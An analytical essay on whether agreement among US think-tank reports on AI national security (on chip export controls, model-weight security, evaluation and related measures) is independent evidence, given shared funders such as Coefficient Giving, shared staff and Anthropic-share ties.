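# Shared funders and staff behind agreeing AI security reports, and what their agreement proves

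## The reports, what they recommend in common, and why independence matters

In recent years several American think tanks, which are research organisations that study public policy and publish advice for governments, have taken up advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security matter. They focus in particular on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Their advice overlaps a good deal, and many of their reports recommend that the US government keep the best AI chips out of China and see that AI companies guard their models against theft. Readers usually trust advice more when they find it in five places than when they find it in one.

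However, the people who wrote these reports often know each other. Many have held the same fellowships or worked for the same employers. Several of the organisations have also taken money from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. These ties affect how much a reader learns from finding the same advice in a fifth report after reading four, though they don't make the advice wrong.

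### The organisations and their customers

Officials, congressional staff and journalists usually read think tank reports for free. Government contracts, foundations, companies and private donors fund the work. In return, sponsors get research on questions they care about and some chance that it will reach someone with the power to act on it. That chance depends on the think tank's reputation for honest work, so most think tanks publish rules on donors and conflicts of interest.

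Six organisations matter most for this subject. RAND, which began after the Second World War as an adviser to the US Air Force, does much of its research under contract for the federal government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington defence think tank that calls itself bipartisan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) covers foreign policy and defence more broadly, and has an AI centre that writes on chip controls. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to continue the work of a government commission on AI he had chaired. The Institute for Progress (IFP) works on innovation policy, such as building permits, research funding and skilled immigration.

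### The sample

The earliest report in the sample is *Defense in Depth*. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, delivered the 247-page action plan to the State Department in February 2024 under a $250,000 federal contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke to more than two hundred people. They warn that someone could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. They state on the first page that the views are theirs and not the department's.

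In the RAND paper, published in early 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel B. Predd name five problems that AGI would pose for national security: decisive weapons that emerge suddenly, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. Mitre presented the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025 (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

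Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper sets out a strategy in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from bidding for AI dominance, while keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and strengthening their own economies and armed forces.

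The other three documents are responses to the same request. On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and the White House then invited ideas from the public through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that ran it, posted 10,068 responses. Responders bore their own costs, so the government did not pay CSET, CNAS or IFP for their advice, although it had paid Gladstone. CSET credits its submission to the whole staff. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), the CNAS submission, has eight authors. IFP (2025) named no individual authors.

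The comparison also includes *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a CNAS paper on how the government should manage AI risk. Egan and Withers had both worked on the March submission. The last work in the comparison is RAND's report on its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a development in AI.

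### What the authors ask for

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Export controls forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside those systems.

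Four of the documents list recommendations that can be compared. In the table, "absent" means the item is missing from the document's own summary of its recommendations or, in IFP's case, from the full text.

| Recommendation | Harris and colleagues (Gladstone) | CSET | Chilukuri and colleagues (CNAS) | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Recommended, within mandatory "safeguards" for developers | Absent | Recommended: "uplift security requirements" | Recommended: "nation-state-grade" security |
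| Government testing of frontier models | Recommended in a stronger form: an agency with "licensing powers" | Recommended: "AI evaluation science" | Recommended loosely: "capacity to understand and engage" | Recommended, with a "national security mission" |
| Government AI talent | Recommended: "education and training" | Recommended: "scholarship-for-service" | Absent; wants foreign talent for the country at large | Recommended in part: expert staff for two agencies |
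| Chip export controls | Recommended, across the "AI supply chain" | Recommended, with allies and with regular evaluation | Recommended: "better restrict adversaries" | Recommended: "conditional" controls and a wider ban |
| Alignment and interpretability funding | Recommended: "AGI-scalable alignment research" | In part: research into "testing methods" | Recommended in part: "robustness and reliability" | Recommended: an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project |
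| Incident reporting | In part: a framework of "Indications and Warnings" | Recommended: "AI incident reporting programs" | Absent | Absent |
| Domestic computing and energy | Absent | Absent | Recommended: "fast-track" secure infrastructure | Recommended: "Special Compute Zones" |

Nobody opposes any of the seven items outright. Authors who dislike a measure, or who have no view on it, tend to leave it out, and from the outside the two are hard to tell apart. (There is open conflict on a neighbouring question, whether companies should be free to publish model weights, which CSET encourages and the Gladstone authors would consider outlawing.)

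Fairly few recommendations recur, in the sense that most reports in the sample make them in substance. All four groups ask for chip controls, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. All except CSET also ask for protection of model weights. Government evaluation of frontier models and public money for safety research qualify if one accepts loose wording. Incident reporting does not qualify because only CSET explicitly asks for it, although CNAS (2025) listed readiness for serious AI incidents among the capacities that government needs when it released the report by Egan and colleagues. The sample is divided on domestic computing. IFP wants clusters of at least five gigawatts, whereas the Gladstone report, according to TIME, recommends that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

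Two of the sampled reports have no column in the table. Mitre and Predd set out problems against which a government can judge its strategies, so their paper shouldn't be counted as support for a list of measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly argues for a posture that states should take towards one another. The Center for AI Safety's submission to the White House, sent through its advocacy arm, follows the same plan and shows its practical side more clearly. In it, the centre suggests moving the government's AI Safety Institute towards enforcing export controls, whereas IFP and CSET both want the institute to evaluate models.

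The sample is also not typical of the organisations that answered the White House. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), IFP staff used AI to sort the 10,068 responses and found 721 from organisations, containing 4,784 separate recommendations. Only 194 of those, about 4%, concerned export controls, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure. Think tanks leaned towards security and export controls more than other kinds of organisation did, while frontier AI developers tended not to discuss evidence about risks. Some of the agreement in the table may therefore reflect who works at national security think tanks and what their readers expect.

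### One heading, several measures

The reports in the table agree most clearly on chip controls, but even here a shared heading covers considerable differences between their recommendations.

IFP begins by arguing that the existing ban on selling advanced chips to China weakens American firms in the markets they lose and gives foreign customers a reason to design American parts out of their products. It proposes conditional controls that would strictly limit chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, but exempt chips with security features such as a location check. Its first target is a licence exception that let most foreign firms buy up to 1,700 advanced chips each, with no cap per country. Sixty shell companies could use it to collect about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. IFP would cut the allowance in countries known for smuggling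 and restore it for chips that report their location. Yet in the same submission, IFP also calls for a tougher ban that covers the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is well suited to running trained models because it moves data to and from memory at four terabytes per second, compared with 1.6 for the best Chinese chip.

The Center for AI Safety would require location verification on advanced chips, while IFP would give sellers more freedom if their chips include it. An official could cite both in support of location verification and still not know whether to loosen the rules for firms that comply.

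CSET is more cautious. It wants the Commerce Department to work through scenarios, including China's likely countermeasures, before it adopts a new control, and to review the results afterwards. CSET also warns against overuse of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington restricts goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The department had widened that rule in December 2024, as Allen and Goldston (2025) recount in their CSIS study, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. Chilukuri and colleagues ask in their summary only for "improved" controls, which most of the others could accept.

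The Gladstone report supports chip controls for yet another purpose. It proposes that the government explore export licences tied to on-chip monitoring, so that regulators could detect large training runs and enforce a legal limit on them. China is one of several concerns behind the proposal. The limit would also apply to American companies, and it is hard to imagine IFP, with its compute zones, accepting that.

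A careless count of support for export controls can include even their critics. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank outside the sample, included an item called "Reorient AI Export Controls" in its response to the White House. It asked the government to move away from a "reactive, restrictive approach" while keeping some targeted limits. IFP had the same difficulty with its database, where most of the 194 recommendations were about making controls stronger or more effective, but many were about making them lighter for American companies.

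These differences matter when legislators have to vote on a bill. By April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment published that month, argued that controls on chips and hardware would not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. A legislator would have learned little about the think tanks' views on the bill from knowing that they all favoured export controls. It is more useful to compare the specific measures they recommend, including the conditions and purpose of each, and on those they agree less than the table suggests.

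### Two senses of "robust"

People who write about AI policy often praise a recommendation as robust, which can mean two things. A recommendation is robust across scenarios if it does well in many different futures, and robust across authors if analysts reach it separately, by different routes.

The first sense comes from planning under uncertainty, and the RAND group relies on it. Mitre and Predd point out in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not any company reaches AGI, a threshold that may be impossible to identify. Participants in a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, reached a similar view. Their main finding, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which AGI or something beyond it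 arrives within five years.

Incident reporting is advice that is robust in the first sense but not the second. If progress in AI stalls, agencies still learn from the failures of ordinary systems in hospitals, banks and courts, and developers still find out where their products break. If progress speeds up, the same reports give early warning of something worse. The scheme is useful in either case, though it requires some paperwork from companies. Even so, only one of the four groups in the table clearly recommends it.

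Chip controls are nearly the reverse case. Every group asks for them, but their value depends heavily on what happens next. They work as long as advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power and China cannot make enough good chips for itself. The Gladstone report concedes that the first condition may not last, because better algorithms need less computing power for the same capability, and controlling chips could eventually become impractical. IFP's worry about foreign replacements concerns the second condition. If both conditions fail, the controls cost American companies sales and add very little security. The groups therefore agree on a policy that is not robust across scenarios. It is harder to tell whether their agreement counts as robustness across authors, because the definition requires that the analysts reached their conclusions separately.

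Robustness across authors is easily mistaken for robustness across scenarios. If ten authors recommend a measure but all expect AGI soon and expect computing power to remain scarce, they have tested it against only one scenario. A reader can check robustness across scenarios from a single report, by following the reasoning and changing the assumptions, but has to know something about the authors to check robustness across them.

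### What agreement can prove

It can be reasonable to infer that a measure is probably right because several bodies recommend it. Different analysts make different mistakes, so there is no obvious reason for them all to recommend the same bad measure, whereas the merits of a good measure give every competent analyst a reason to recommend it. When people who have worked separately agree, those merits are therefore often the best explanation.

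The argument depends on the words "worked separately". If two newspapers report that a bridge has closed, and each sent a reporter to the river, the second story confirms the first, since the second reporter is unlikely to have invented the same closure. If both papers instead printed the same news agency story, both repeat any mistake the agency made, and a reader who sees both has only one piece of evidence. In an intermediate case, the second editor uses the agency's story but telephones the bridge authority before printing it. The second paper then adds some evidence, though less than a reporter on the spot would have.

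The two reporters have what is technically called conditional independence, and the two agency customers lack it. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a recommendation is sound, knowing one report's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. The condition matters because good reporters usually agree anyway, since they are looking at the same bridge. If we know the bridge is open and the first paper has wrongly reported it closed, that error gives us no reason to expect the same error in the second paper, provided the papers used separate reporters. If both papers ran the same agency story, the second almost certainly made the error too.

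IFP takes its standard for how well a data centre should protect model weights from an earlier RAND study, in which "Security Level 4" means that a defender can withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. IFP then asks the Defense Department to build a pilot cluster to that level. If RAND set the standard wrongly, IFP has repeated the error, so their agreement on this detail is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. IFP depends on RAND only partly, however, because it also argues separately that the market will supply too little security, since AI companies are racing one another and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind.

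The overlap is much greater within RAND. Mitre told the Senate that his testimony came from his paper with Predd, and he and Predd also introduced RAND's newsletter on AGI. Both are among the series editors of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A bibliography would list four items, but the paper, the testimony and the newsletter are better treated as one source. The edited volume should count as more than a repeat of that source, because scholars from outside RAND contributed to it.

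The organisations have their own statements about independence. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work, takes no institutional positions and names its donors every year. RAND describes a demanding review process and discloses who paid for each published study. Rules like these protect authors from sponsors who want a particular answer. They were not meant to ensure that authors at CNAS and RAND reason separately from each other, and honest analysts can still share a teacher, a data source or a mistaken assumption.

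The White House's request is another, less obvious common cause. The notice used the phrase "America's AI dominance", and Chilukuri and colleagues use it in their opening sentence. Three groups answering the same questions for the same reader in the same few weeks will naturally produce similar headings. But the request cannot explain all of the agreement. The Center for Data Innovation also answered it and asked for a less restrictive approach to exports, and the Gladstone report had recommended chip controls to a different administration a year earlier.

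## How grants can make think-tank reports agree

Grants can lead two think tanks to the same conclusion in several ways, most of which need no instruction from the donor. A grantmaker may fund people who already hold a view (selection), or its money may change what people conclude or publish (influence). Analysts whose views attract no funding also tend to move on to other work, so the reports they would have written never appear (survival). This changes which reports a reader finds, even when every author is honest.

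Selection and survival alone can make a minority view look like the majority view, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 analysts have studied a licensing rule for AI, and 40 of them favour it. A foundation pays 20 of those 40 to write full time, and each publishes two reports a year. The other 80 analysts write in their spare time, and each publishes one report every two years. Supporters then produce 50 reports a year and opponents produce 30. A reader who counts reports will conclude that five in eight experts favour the rule, when only two in five do.

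The 20 funded analysts had reached their view before they received the grants, and some may have reached it independently, so their agreement is still some evidence for it. If the foundation had instead persuaded 20 undecided analysts to support the rule, their reports would mostly repeat the foundation's judgment.

### Choosing the problem and the people

Coefficient Giving took up AI risk about ten years ago, when few foundations were interested in it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the probability looked low but the outcome would be so large that it deserved attention. This choice of problem narrows what grantees will write about. A foundation worried mainly about unemployment would have paid for different reports, and its grantees could have left out chip controls without disagreeing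 with anyone about them.

Coefficient Giving's latest open call for AI governance proposals, which invited short expressions of interest in six subject areas, closed on 25 January 2026. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the call was based on the premise that AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, perhaps within 15 years, because people misuse it or lose control of it. A researcher who thinks export controls do more harm than good could still apply in good faith, but one who rejects that premise probably wouldn't. Coefficient has since moved staff time from the call to finding gaps itself, so its own employees will choose more of what it funds.

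Coefficient Giving explains in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also helps create organisations that it thinks should exist. Quick decisions by small teams suit a funder that expects powerful AI within a few years, but they also mean that one grantmaker's blind spot can affect many grants.

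The gifts to RAND show selection most clearly, because the funder backed a person whose judgment it trusted and let him choose the projects. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and asked for no particular study. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. The stated reason was Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, including at CSET and in the White House.

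This kind of selection can make grantees' agreement more trustworthy. If a grantmaker is good at spotting careful analysts, its grantees will agree partly because careful people tend to reach sound conclusions. But a grantmaker with a mistaken view of AI may take agreement with that view as a sign that an analyst is careful, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### Hiring, publication and renewal

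Most of a policy grant goes on salaries, and selection happens again when the think tank hires. A director with money for work on AI risk advertises for people who want to do that work. Coefficient's money has also paid the salaries of fellows placed in think tanks and in government. Influence can also begin once analysts are hired, because they learn from colleagues which objections to take seriously. Analysts selected for a view will usually have argued for it before the grant, whereas those influenced by the money will have changed position afterwards.

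Rules on editorial independence mostly concern the next stage, publication. CSET's *Funding Policy* requires employees to disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and the centre keeps a register that it reviews twice a year. Someone with a conflict may have to add a disclosure to the report or leave the project. CSET says that its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from its own staff, who look for areas where more data would help. Such rules do little to limit a donor who only chooses the topic and the team. The critics discussed below object mostly to that kind of power, and none of them identifies a report that Coefficient rewrote.

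Grantees who want their funding renewed have a reason to think about the funder's preferences. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its funding of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans and expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones. A director hoping for an increase that large can be swayed by a guess about what the funder would dislike, even if the funder has said nothing and the guess is wrong.

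Some contributors to forums on AI safety funding say that grantees avoid working with the political right because they fear losing Coefficient's money. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with events in 2025. CNAS and CSET both sent advice to the Trump White House that year, and in October John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, gave the keynote speech at a CSET conference. A narrower claim, that grantees avoid joint projects with conservative campaigners, is harder to check because projects that grantees decide against leave no record. Coefficient's closest public answer was a reply to a different accusation. A spokesperson told Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks.

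Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory, in November 2025. When Smith asked Coefficient's Berger whether safety organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that they clearly would not. He was arguing for philanthropy, on the grounds that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. That is a good argument, but his answer also implies that the range of organisations now publishing on AI risk reflects what a small number of donors thought worth funding.

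But people whose views Coefficient doesn't support can find other money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and one of the funder's harshest critics, has started his own political fund focused on AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Opponents of regulation, who have allies in industry, can therefore survive without Coefficient's money more easily than analysts whose views please neither side.

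### What CSET, RAND and CNAS received

The same grant can matter a great deal to one think tank and very little to another. CSET is at one extreme, having received $55 million from Coefficient in 2019, the year it opened, and about $40 million more in 2021 (sources differ on the exact amount). CSET's public donor list puts only Coefficient, under its former name Open Philanthropy, in the top band of $10 million or more. Six donors, including Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, are in the band from $1 million to just under $10 million.

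If the list covers CSET's whole history, CSET has received most of its philanthropic income from Coefficient. The bands allow a rough calculation of the share. If every other donor gave the most its band allows, their gifts come to about $66 million, and Coefficient's $95 million is about three fifths of the total. If they all gave the least, Coefficient's share is above nine tenths.

CSET may no longer have depended on Open Philanthropy when it answered the White House in March 2025. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) doesn't list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors, and the only two gifts of $1 million or more came from Google.org and a donor named Craig Falls. A think tank can spend a large grant over several years, so CSET may still have been using the earlier money. But an analyst there who hoped to please the next year's donors would have had several besides Open Philanthropy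 to consider.

The founding grant probably had more effect by allowing CSET to exist than by putting any pressure on authors. In the annual report, Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, describes CSET as the first Washington think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology, and says it quickly became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy. Without the grant, much of that research would probably not exist, or would have come from people with other interests.

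At RAND the proportions are reversed. After the first $5.5 million, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among several projects, including RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. In 2024 Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million for a training programme and a research fund. It then gave $6 million, all of which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. In September 2025 it gave another $10 million. The five gifts total $34.5 million over about two and a half years.

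RAND's *How We're Funded* reports income of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year and more than 380 funders. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71%, of that income. If RAND's income was similar in the two years before, Coefficient's gifts made up about 3% of the three-year total, far too little to say that Coefficient pays for RAND.

Still, the gifts can have more effect than 3% suggests. Agencies commission studies to answer their own questions, whereas RAND can spend a gift on questions that no agency has asked, and it says it relies on philanthropy to do this. Contributions and foundation grants together brought in $91.4 million in 2025, and a $10 million gift equals 11% of that sum. The share must be higher still within the centre that received the $6 million, though RAND does not break down its income by research centre.

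CNAS falls somewhere between the two. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance, and a grant of $8.3 million followed in 2025. The 2022 grant is about $1.7 million a year, enough to pay eight or nine researchers if each costs $200,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, not a CNAS figure). For comparison, eight people wrote the CNAS submission to the White House. Because CNAS also works on defence budgets, alliances and much else, the grants must make up a larger share of its spending on AI than of its total spending.

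### Muehlhauser's list and the recurring recommendations

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) came out in the same month as the first RAND gift and lists measures that Muehlhauser thought would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He wrote as an individual and said that further analysis might show any of the measures to be harmful. He was also an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and held no shares in the company. Muehlhauser recommended many of the policy grants, and the list records what he believed roughly two years before the think tanks wrote to the White House.

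| Muehlhauser's idea | Nearest counterpart in the sample |
|---|---|
| Control the export of frontier models | Harris and colleagues would consider outlawing the publication of weights; CSET encourages publication |
| Require security features on advanced chips | IFP and the Center for AI Safety on location checks; Harris and colleagues on monitoring |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Harris and colleagues in part, through export licences tied to monitoring |
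| License the development of frontier models | Harris and colleagues |
| Require strong information security for frontier models | Recurring: all but CSET |
| Require safety tests and an independent audit | Recurring in a milder form, as government evaluation |
| Fund research on alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Recurring, if one accepts loose wording |
| Fund defensive security research | IFP in part, through a secure pilot cluster |
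| Let companies cooperate on safety under antitrust law | Not among the seven items compared |
| Require incident reporting | CSET |
| Clarify developers' legal liability | Not among the seven items compared |
| Create ways to shut down large clusters quickly | Not among the seven items compared |

Three of the four recurring recommendations appear on the list. Muehlhauser deliberately left out the fourth, chip export controls, on which the sampled reports agree most. He noted that the government had already imposed major controls and that he saw both advantages and drawbacks in them. He allowed that they might be a necessary complement to some of his other ideas, because controls on chipmaking equipment keep the supply chain from splitting, which makes it easier to add safety measures later.

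Muehlhauser also doubted the value of what he called "US boosting", such as subsidies for chip factories, because it might bring powerful AI sooner. CNAS, which had received money from his organisation, nevertheless asked the government to fast-track domestic computing infrastructure.

The closest match to the whole list is the Gladstone report, and the State Department paid for that one.

The grants explain the agreement on security requirements better than the agreement on chip controls. Muehlhauser favoured security requirements, so he may have funded people who already supported them, or his grants may have influenced what the grantees recommended. He was lukewarm about chip controls, which all the grantees recommended, so the grants are a much less likely explanation for that agreement.

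Even where the items match, the list doesn't show who got the ideas from whom. Muehlhauser said that none of the ideas were original to him and that experts had begun to work out the details of most of them. Some of those experts may have worked at organisations he funded. The items would match equally well whether he learned the case for protecting model weights from a grantee, a grantee learned it from him, or both read the same earlier paper.

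The post did include one small way to turn opinions into projects. Muehlhauser linked to a form where readers with relevant skills, contacts or money could offer to develop or promote the ideas, and he and some colleagues would see the answers. Such a form attracts people who already like the ideas and gives the funder their names.

### Schmidt, technology companies, defence contractors and government

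Critics mention Coefficient more than any other shared funder, but it is not the only one. *Superintelligence Strategy* has three authors, and two of them are linked to CSET by gifts, directly or through a company. Eric Schmidt, who also founded SCSP, gave CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences, one of his philanthropies, is on CSET's longer donor list. Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, another CSET donor. Even so, CSET and Hendrycks's centre want the government's AI Safety Institute to do different work.

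Technology companies have more obvious commercial interests. Google, whose charitable arm was one of CSET's two largest donors in 2025, develops frontier models and designs its own AI chips. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999. Nvidia, which loses sales when the US tightens chip controls, gave less than $15,000. CSET continued to recommend controls but warned against overusing them, a warning Nvidia would presumably welcome. Such a small gift probably doesn't explain the warning, especially since CSET gave reasons for it.

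Leidos and Forterra, which sell technology to the American armed forces, were also among the 2025 donors. Contractors like these gain when the government treats AI as a military contest. They have less at stake in the details of model evaluation, so their gifts may help explain why a think tank studies Chinese military AI but not what it recommends about testing.

Government is by far the largest funder in the group. It funds RAND every year and paid for the whole Gladstone report. RAND's sponsors in 2025 included the Pentagon's AI office and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. Officials who commission a study usually decide the question, and an agency responsible for competition with China is likely to ask how to compete rather than whether to. This is another case of a funder selecting the problem, and it gives RAND and Gladstone a common starting point unrelated to Coefficient.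 A reader who looks only at philanthropic ties will miss it.

### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in its $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." The couple have no stake in OpenAI, although their foundation gave its nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

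The transfer means that Moskovitz will not grow richer from those shares, but the philanthropy still can. A Coefficient employee who recommends a grant for policy research may own no Anthropic stock but still works for an organisation that will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

In September 2026, Kevin Bass, a critic of the AI safety movement, made this a formal accusation in a post calling for a congressional investigation. Bass (2026) wrote that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. He argued that Anthropic's success enriches the foundation, which funds warnings about AI and the organisations that would help to regulate it, and that those organisations therefore need Anthropic to succeed. His main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities,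 which he described as "on Anthropic's payroll".

Parts of this argument are overstated. Forbes put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in November 2025. If that sum included the stake at its old value and nothing else changed, the $7.7 billion stake would be about 45% of the new total, a large share but not a majority. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder. A grant from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares also differs from a salary paid by Anthropic, because Anthropic cannot withdraw the grant.

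After these corrections, a weaker version of the charge is still plausible, that grantees' advice could affect the value of an asset that pays for their grants. Controls that keep Chinese developers short of chips help every American developer, including Anthropic. Mandatory security and testing would cost Anthropic money, but might cost its less careful rivals more. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported a similar charge, that the safety movement promotes regulation that will favour Anthropic. Coefficient declined to comment, while Anthropic said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

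The timing is evidence against the shares explaining the policy agreement. Coefficient paid for CSET's launch in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and CSET's early work on the importance of AI chips also came before the investment, so the shares could not have caused either. They could help sustain the agreement now by giving the funder an incentive to continue a programme it adopted for other reasons.

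Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, thinks the bias shows in what Coefficient refuses to fund. Transformer reports her accusation that it turned her group down "because they serve Anthropic's interests." The grantmakers may simply think a pause is a bad idea or cannot be won. The motive makes little difference to a reader of think-tank reports, because either way fewer analysts are paid to work on a pause than on evaluation or chip controls.

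Berger came closest to answering this in his interview with Smith, published eleven days before Bass's post. Smith raised the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger answered, adding that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in those disputes as others. He pointed out that it shares notes and areas of interest with the OpenAI Foundation. This is a fair answer about taking sides between the two companies, but Smith did not ask how the shares affect the philanthropy's future budget, and Berger did not address it.

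In October 2026, Coefficient committed some of the future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, as reported in Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Any gains that go to the charity cannot pay for AI policy work, so the pledge weakens the loop that Bass describes, to the extent that it covers the investments he has in mind.

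The connection to Anthropic may soon grow through other donors. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for new AI wealth, but Berger said he had "basically no idea" what would come, because the donors are individuals. Coefficient says it is expanding its grantees now partly so that they can use larger sums if a wave of new philanthropic money arrives.

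New donors would make the field more independent only if they decided for themselves what to fund. Coefficient has acknowledged that AI safety funding is concentrated in its hands, and in October 2025 it asked others to correct its blind spots. Transformer points out that Anthropic employees who donate will not correct them if they let Coefficient choose the projects. Many of these employees already share a worldview with safety organisations' staff, so they might back similar projects even without Coefficient's advice.

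Dependence on the same few companies also exposes grantees to the same shock. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* presents independent scrutiny of AI as increasingly tied to the market value of the firms being scrutinized. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of questions prepared for a strategy meeting, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies' value or revenue was to fall by 80% within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz was heavily exposed. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. If a crash ended both the funding and the reports recommending evaluation and security, readers would have rough evidence that the funding had sustained the number of reports, but they would not learn whether the recommendations were sound.

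### Weiss-Blatt's totals and Sacks's charge

The most widely quoted sums come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning danger to humanity's survival. In December 2023, according to Techdirt's *2023*, she counted half a billion dollars given since 2014 by funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Most came from Coefficient. The figure excluded funding for work on near-term problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. By November 2025, according to Roytburg, her total had passed $1 billion and included gifts from Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

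Sacks, then still at the White House, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The funding exists, but the poll doesn't connect it to public opinion. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that opinion changed where the money went and not elsewhere.

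Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. If a billion dollars had bought public opinion, the public would probably repeat the donors' message. Adelstein also said, correctly, that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it, though their belief doesn't support it either. Weiss-Blatt calls the network top-down rather than grassroots. Her map shows hundreds of separate organisations with common donors and similar language. That pattern could come from central direction, or from a funder that finds like-minded groups and leaves them alone.

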